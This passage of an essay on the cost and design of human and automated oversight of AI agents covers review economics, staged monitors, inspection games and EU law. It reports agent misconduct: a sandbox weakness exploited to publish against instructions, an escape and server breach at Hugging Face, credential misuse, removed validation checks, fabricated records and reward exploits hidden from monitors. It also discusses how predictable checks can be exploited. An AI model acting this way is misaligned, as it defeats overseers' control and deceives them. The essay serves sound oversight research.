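Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails. With errors planted in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 16 units for each one caught would sustain the same effort at the same average cost of 0.64 units per task. The reviewer would earn the bonus once in 25 tasks instead of once in 125. Planted errors take up review time and have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. The method is easy to adapt to agents, since the vendor in Anthropic's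 study did much the same by changing only the text on the screen.

Yin and colleagues applied assumed effort formulas to existing survey and protein data, so their experiments didn't test whether people respond to such payments. There is some evidence that effort falls as AI improves. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and critical. The incentive model predicts this, but habit could also explain it. The difference matters because a bonus can change how much effort a reviewer chooses to make but may do little for someone who is tired.

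### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Even a motivated reviewer needs useful information to review. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh use the fieldwork to examine steering (setting an agent's instructions and limits before a run), monitoring during the run and auditing afterward.

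One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

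Auditing agents' steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read the messages, and more time to judge whether any of the steps were wrong. Asking an agent to explain its actions is quicker but unreliable, because its explanation may not match what it did.

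A well-chosen signal can replace much of the reading that monitoring requires. In one task, an agent had to determine when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. A researcher checked the analysis with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong. This is visible at a glance, but the plot doesn't reveal every error. Python counts from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The team examined the runs afterwards rather than watching them continuously, so the case suggests what a live display should show but doesn't test how well people monitor agents in real time.

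Steering uses the user's attention before the run starts. The user can restrict which files and services the agent may reach, require approval for consequential actions, or break the task into smaller steps. An instruction to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut in the first task, but someone would have had to anticipate the shortcut.

Passi and Singh conclude that the ability to intervene is of little use unless the overseer also understands the agent, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. They want developers to provide usable records and controls, and employers to give overseers enough time, training and authority. Otherwise, they argue, overseers mainly serve to take the blame. The fieldwork shows in detail how errors go unnoticed, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or how much any of these practices would help.

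### A simulated overseer that learns to trust

Automated tests can also measure the demand on human attention. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small language models that wasted people's time by asking for clarification when the request was already clear. For example, a model would ask which draft to send to Sam when there was only one. To measure how much supervision the models would require, the researchers simulated an overseer that monitors a family of tasks less as its trust in the agent on those tasks increases.

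The overseer's trust *t* starts at 0.5 for each family, and the overseer watches each run with probability 1 − *t*. Trust rises by 0.1 after each watched run without a fault, up to a maximum of 0.95, and drops to 0 when the overseer sees a fault. Starting from 0.5, trust reaches the maximum after five watched runs without a fault, which takes about 23 runs on average because the overseer skips many. The overseer then watches only one run in 20 on average. If the agent began to fail every time, the overseer would need 20 runs on average to notice.

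Zavattari and colleagues measure the overseer's workload as

burden = (watched runs + cost × interventions) / all runs,

with a cost of 2 per intervention. In one test of Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, the overseer watched 61 of 200 runs and intervened in 10, for a burden of (61 + 20)/200, or 0.405. Retraining the model cut its failures from 28 to 10, a drop of 64%, but the burden fell by only 28%. Most of the burden came from watching, and trust recovers gradually.

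The burden measures the overseer's workload, not the harm the overseer fails to prevent, so an overseer that never watched would have a burden of zero. Before the retraining, 18 of the 28 failures happened in runs that the overseer didn't watch, and these added nothing to the burden.

The overseer is simulated, so its behaviour is not data on people. Human annotators confirmed that its verdicts on individual runs were reasonable, but nobody compared its rules for trusting and watching agents with human behaviour. It also detects every fault in the runs it watches, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

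### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

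The article sets no monitoring interval, minimum number of checks or maximum number of agents per person. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

For other high-risk systems, an organisation could choose approval of each action, live supervision with a stop button, or a combination. Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, saying they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Article 14 contains no such general rule, but approving every action without reading it would hardly count as effective oversight. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the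 necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't specify how much time those people should have.

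## Deciding how much oversight is worth its cost

Since the law doesn't say how much review time to provide, each organisation has to work out how much is worth paying for. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

chance of an error × detection rate × loss prevented > cost of the review.

The detection rate is the share of errors that the review catches. The cost includes the reviewer's time or the monitor's tokens, any delay to the agent, and the expected losses from false alarms.

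### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day. Of these, 950 are reversible, such as edits to a draft, and 50 are irreversible, such as payments. Each review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors.

| Actions | Number per day | Share wrong | Loss per error | Daily loss without review | Loss prevented by reviewing all | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reversible | 950 | 2% | $5 | $95 | $76 | $950 |
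| irreversible | 50 | 1% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $50 |
| total | 1,000 | – | – | $1,095 | $876 | $1,000 |

Reviewing every action costs the company $1,000 a day and prevents $876 in losses, which leaves it $124 worse off than if it reviewed nothing. Reviewing only the payments, which are irreversible, costs $50 and prevents $800 in losses. Payments go wrong half as often as edits, but reviewing a payment prevents an average loss of $16, compared with 8 cents for an edit. A manager who knew only the overall average of 88 cents per review would wrongly conclude that no review was worth its $1 cost.

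False alarms and delays change this result only if they are very expensive. Even if they doubled the cost of a review to $2, as false alarms did in the fixed-interval example, that cost would still be far below $16.

The next dollar should go to the check that prevents the most further loss. Once every payment has had one review, a second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors prevents another $3.20 in losses per payment, 40 times as much as a first review of an edit. A third reviewer would prevent only 64 cents. The best plan is therefore to review each payment twice and not review edits, which costs $100 and prevents $960 in losses. But if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second review prevents much less.

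### Approval beforehand, sampling afterwards

Irreversible actions need approval beforehand, whereas a reversible action can go ahead at once and a reviewer can correct it later.

Some actions are reversible only for a short time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then submitted its method publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Publishing should therefore be grouped with payments as hard to reverse, even though a post can be deleted.

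Sampling reversible actions is useful mainly as a warning, since it prevents few losses directly. In the example, reviewing a random 5% of the edits costs about $48 a day and prevents about $4 in losses. But suppose a software update raises the share of wrong edits from 2% to 20%. The daily loss rises from $95 to $950, and reviewers find about eight errors a day instead of fewer than one. If the company fixes the problem a day sooner because of the sampling, it saves $855, enough to pay for 18 days of sampling.

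### Cheap checks on everything, costly checks on a few

A cheap filter can make some reviews of edits worthwhile. Suppose a program checks every edit for 1 cent, flags 90% of the wrong ones and sends all flagged edits to the $1 reviewer. The result depends on how many sound edits it also flags:

| Sound edits flagged | Edits reviewed per day | Cost of filter and reviews | Loss prevented | Net gain |
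|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 | $45 | $68 | $23 |
| 5% | 64 | $73 | $68 | −$5 |

The filter is worth using only if it flags fewer than about 4.5% of sound edits. A filter that flags more of them can still be worth using if the next check takes few resources, which favours running several checks in stages, starting with those that use the fewest resources.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises its stages. Lightweight classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage to catch as many cases as possible. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a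 further stage compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

Simple events can also help determine when to review an agent's actions. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University discusses an OpenAI agent that was collecting public data on medical spending and tried another route when the Australian Medicare website denied it access. Arora argues that a monitor should treat such a sequence as a red flag. A program can detect the sequence using almost no resources, and a review is more useful afterward because an error is more likely.

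### Rare and very large losses

The calculation uses average losses, which past records may badly underestimate. Suppose that, besides the ordinary errors, one irreversible action in a million causes a loss of $20 million. These disasters add $20 to the expected loss per action, as much as ordinary errors add on payments. The company takes about 18,000 irreversible actions a year, so there is a 98% chance that a year's records contain no disaster and therefore show only half the true expected loss on payments.

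A year without a disaster is also weak evidence that disasters are rare. If *n* independent actions pass without a disaster, the upper 95% confidence limit on the disaster rate is about 3/*n*. For a year's payments, that limit is one in 6,000, and the expected loss at that rate would be about $3,300 per payment. The year's records are therefore consistent with a disaster risk that adds anywhere from almost nothing to thousands of dollars to the value of a review.

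The size of losses can be equally hard to estimate. Suppose the smallest possible loss is *m* and the chance that an incident causes a loss greater than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. The average loss is then *m* × α/(α − 1) for any α above 1. This is 6*m* if α is 1.2 and 11*m* if α is 1.1, although in both cases more than half of all losses are below 2*m*. Telling these two values of α apart would take data from roughly 500 incidents. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the calculation no longer works.

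The average loss also doesn't show who bears it. A company with $5 million in assets can afford to lose $200,000. A 1% chance of losing $20 million has the same average, but it could bankrupt the company and leave others to bear the remaining $15 million of the loss. If the company counts only the $5 million it could lose, it will buy too little oversight.

These problems are the main argument for a fixed minimum of oversight, such as requiring approval for every payment whatever the estimated error rate. A minimum protects against bad estimates and the temptation to cut checks after a quiet year. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, published by Diario TI, reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity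 evaluations where OpenAI had no active monitors for this kind of misbehaviour. A rule requiring such monitors in every evaluation would have covered these ones without anyone having to predict the incident.

The argument for pure cost-benefit analysis is that a minimum can take reviews away from places where they would prevent more loss. Suppose the company can do 100 reviews a day. Reviewing each payment twice prevents $960 in losses, but a rule that reserves half the reviews for edits reduces this to $804. A minimum that requires approval of everything could prevent even less, because reviewers get tired and stop reading what they approve.

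A minimum level of monitoring therefore makes most sense for actions whose worst outcome the company or others could not absorb, and for a small random sample of everything else. The company can use the cost-benefit calculation to decide on any monitoring beyond that. OpenAI bases its minimum on what its models can do. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reports that monitoring is now compulsory for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of the stronger model Astra.

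### Measuring the detection rate

Reviewing only the flagged runs isn't enough to calculate a monitor's detection rate. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,100 runs, and reviewers confirm that 40 of the flagged runs were bad. If the other 10,000 runs contain no bad ones, the monitor caught every bad run, but if they contain 160, it caught only 20%.

Reviewers can tell these cases apart by auditing a random sample of the unflagged runs. If they examine 500 of the 10,000 and find three bad runs, the best estimate is that the monitor missed 60, which puts its detection rate at 40%. Because this estimate rests on only three bad runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 76%. If the reviewers recognize only 80% of the bad runs in their sample, the estimate of missed runs rises to 75 and the detection rate falls to about 35%.

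Where the lightweight classifiers run, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next stage, a language model. According to Diario TI, the company is still evaluating whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This audit can find only the problems that the language model recognises.

Planted errors provide a larger sample at lower cost. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. That is precise enough for the payments in the example, because even at a 66% detection rate, a review prevents an average loss of $13. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

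OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that search for new kinds of misaligned behavior. They change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacements for lost records without telling the user. OpenAI can use these cases to test whether its safeguards would detect such behavior. The cases don't show how often it occurs in normal use, because the auditors look for conditions that produce it.

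Running the same task with and without oversight measures the loss that oversight prevents, but live systems rarely allow this. OpenAI instead restarts agents from recorded conversations and has a language model imitate the tools, using the recorded tool calls and a snapshot of the project's files. The agent may detect the test from inconsistencies in the imitation. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Tests can therefore overestimate the error rate as well as underestimate it.

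A detection rate applies only to the activity that a monitor covers. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If errors were equally common in the rest, a monitor that caught 80% of errors in the eligible traffic would catch 60% to 75% of all errors.

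### Agents that respond to inspection

The calculation so far treats errors as accidents unaffected by the inspection schedule. Economists use inspection games to study people who take the schedule into account. In these games, an inspector lacks the resources to check everything, and another player, such as a taxpayer, decides whether to break a rule.

Suppose breaking the rule brings a gain of 2 units, and the penalty for a detected violation is 20. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

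probability of inspection × penalty ≥ gain,

so the inspector needs to check at least 10% of actions. If inspections catch only 80% of violations, the minimum rises to 12.5%.

The checks also have to be unpredictable. If the inspector checks every tenth action, the player can break the rule on the other nine without being penalized. Giving every action an independent 10% chance of inspection takes the same number of checks on average, but the inspector could then catch any violation.

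On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* worried about publishing the rate at which a developer monitors its models. In the inspection game, publishing a rate high enough to deter violations does no harm, because the inspected player still doesn't know which actions the inspector will check. Publishing a lower rate would show the player that it can expect to gain from violations.

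Random checks take longer than evenly spaced ones to find ordinary errors. If each step has an independent 1/*k* chance of a check, an error goes undetected for about *k* steps on average, twice as long as with a check every *k* steps. Checking one random step in each block of *k* steps reduces the average delay to about 0.58*k*, but after that check, the agent can rule out another until the next block.

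An inspector who can't commit to a rate will never eliminate violations. If everyone obeys, inspections find nothing, so the inspector saves money by stopping, and violations start to pay again. In equilibrium, inspecting is worth exactly what it costs, which gives

violation rate = cost of an inspection / (detection rate × loss prevented).

With the figures for payments, this is one violation in 1,600 actions. A harsher penalty lets the inspector check less often but doesn't lower that rate. A binding commitment to inspect slightly more than 12.5% of payments, or about six or seven a day, would remove the incentive to break the rule, which is another argument for a fixed minimum.

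Economists also study which claims to check when verification is costly. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a lender can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit. If the audits are not random, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan, where the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't repay in full. The lender doesn't need to audit the others because nobody gains by falsely claiming to be able to repay. But an AI agent whose reward depends on finishing its task can gain by falsely claiming success, so an overseer with few audits should use most of them on reports of success.

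### Whether penalties mean anything for an AI agent

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models a supervising agent that can spend resources to learn more about what a team of worker agents has produced. He finds that when conditions change, the designer should change the size of the team and keep the incentives the same. The model assumes that agents respond to rewards and penalties. Fines deter people because they want the money for something else, but an AI agent usually owns nothing and may have no stake in whether its run continues.

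Ray also finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers. Under the cost-benefit calculation, the best supervisor would instead go wherever the most preventable loss remains, which may be with the weakest agent. The two differ partly because supervision in Ray's model strengthens workers' incentives as well as revealing their output. Ray compares his agents to reinforcement-learning systems more than to language models alone, and his model isn't a test of whether today's agents behave this way.

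If a detected violation lowers a language model's reward, training makes whatever led to the detection less common. The result may be fewer violations or better-hidden ones. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company therefore keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged, to avoid lowering the detection rate.

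An operator could test for deterrence by telling an agent that the chance of inspection is 1%, 10% or 50% and comparing how often it breaks the rules in each case. If the violation rate didn't change, random inspection would still be useful for measuring errors, but the deterrence condition wouldn't apply to that agent. It can still apply to the company that runs the agent, since companies lose money from fines and lawsuits.

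### How incidents changed OpenAI's oversight

The GitHub submission was one of several incidents that led OpenAI to pause internal access to its long-running model. The existing controls checked actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The company also turned the incidents into tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs.

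The incidents had shown that errors were more likely than the earlier tests suggested, which justified a more expensive monitor. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon as saying that the pause also took down a popular system and set back OpenAI's internal progress.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out. A severity rating should reflect what such a command could have done as well as what it did.

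OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt users less often. In July, the company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access, but that is too short a period to learn much about rare failures. Thezvi objects more generally that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Developers can learn from losses only if the early ones are small enough to survive.

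The Hugging Face incident led to much wider monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites the incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Xataka explains that this figure applies only to monitored model use and varies by type of work.

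Monitoring $10 million worth of model use would therefore cost about $2 million. OpenAI is also reviewing past records to find out how far its agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including government websites. The Indian Express reports that this review costs more than $500,000 a day, so four days cost as much as the monitoring in this example. The comparison favours monitoring only if the monitor would have prevented enough of those incidents.

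OpenAI's evidence for that includes another replay, in which its new monitors reviewed the recorded Hugging Face incident. They raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after the incident, so replaying it is an easier test than facing a new one. A live case in September is stronger evidence. Monitors flagged an escape during a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

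For its most sensitive work, OpenAI now checks on an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. The company is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. In the Hugging Face case, even a check every few hours would have left time to act if it had detected the escape. The shorter interval is worth its extra cost mainly for incidents that unfold faster.

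OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside training models to behave as intended, isolating them and blocking dangerous actions. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* describes a central system that can end a research job and prevent it from using the model again. If the system fails, model outputs stop by default. Stopping them is worthwhile when the expected harm from running agents unmonitored during an outage exceeds the value of the work lost.
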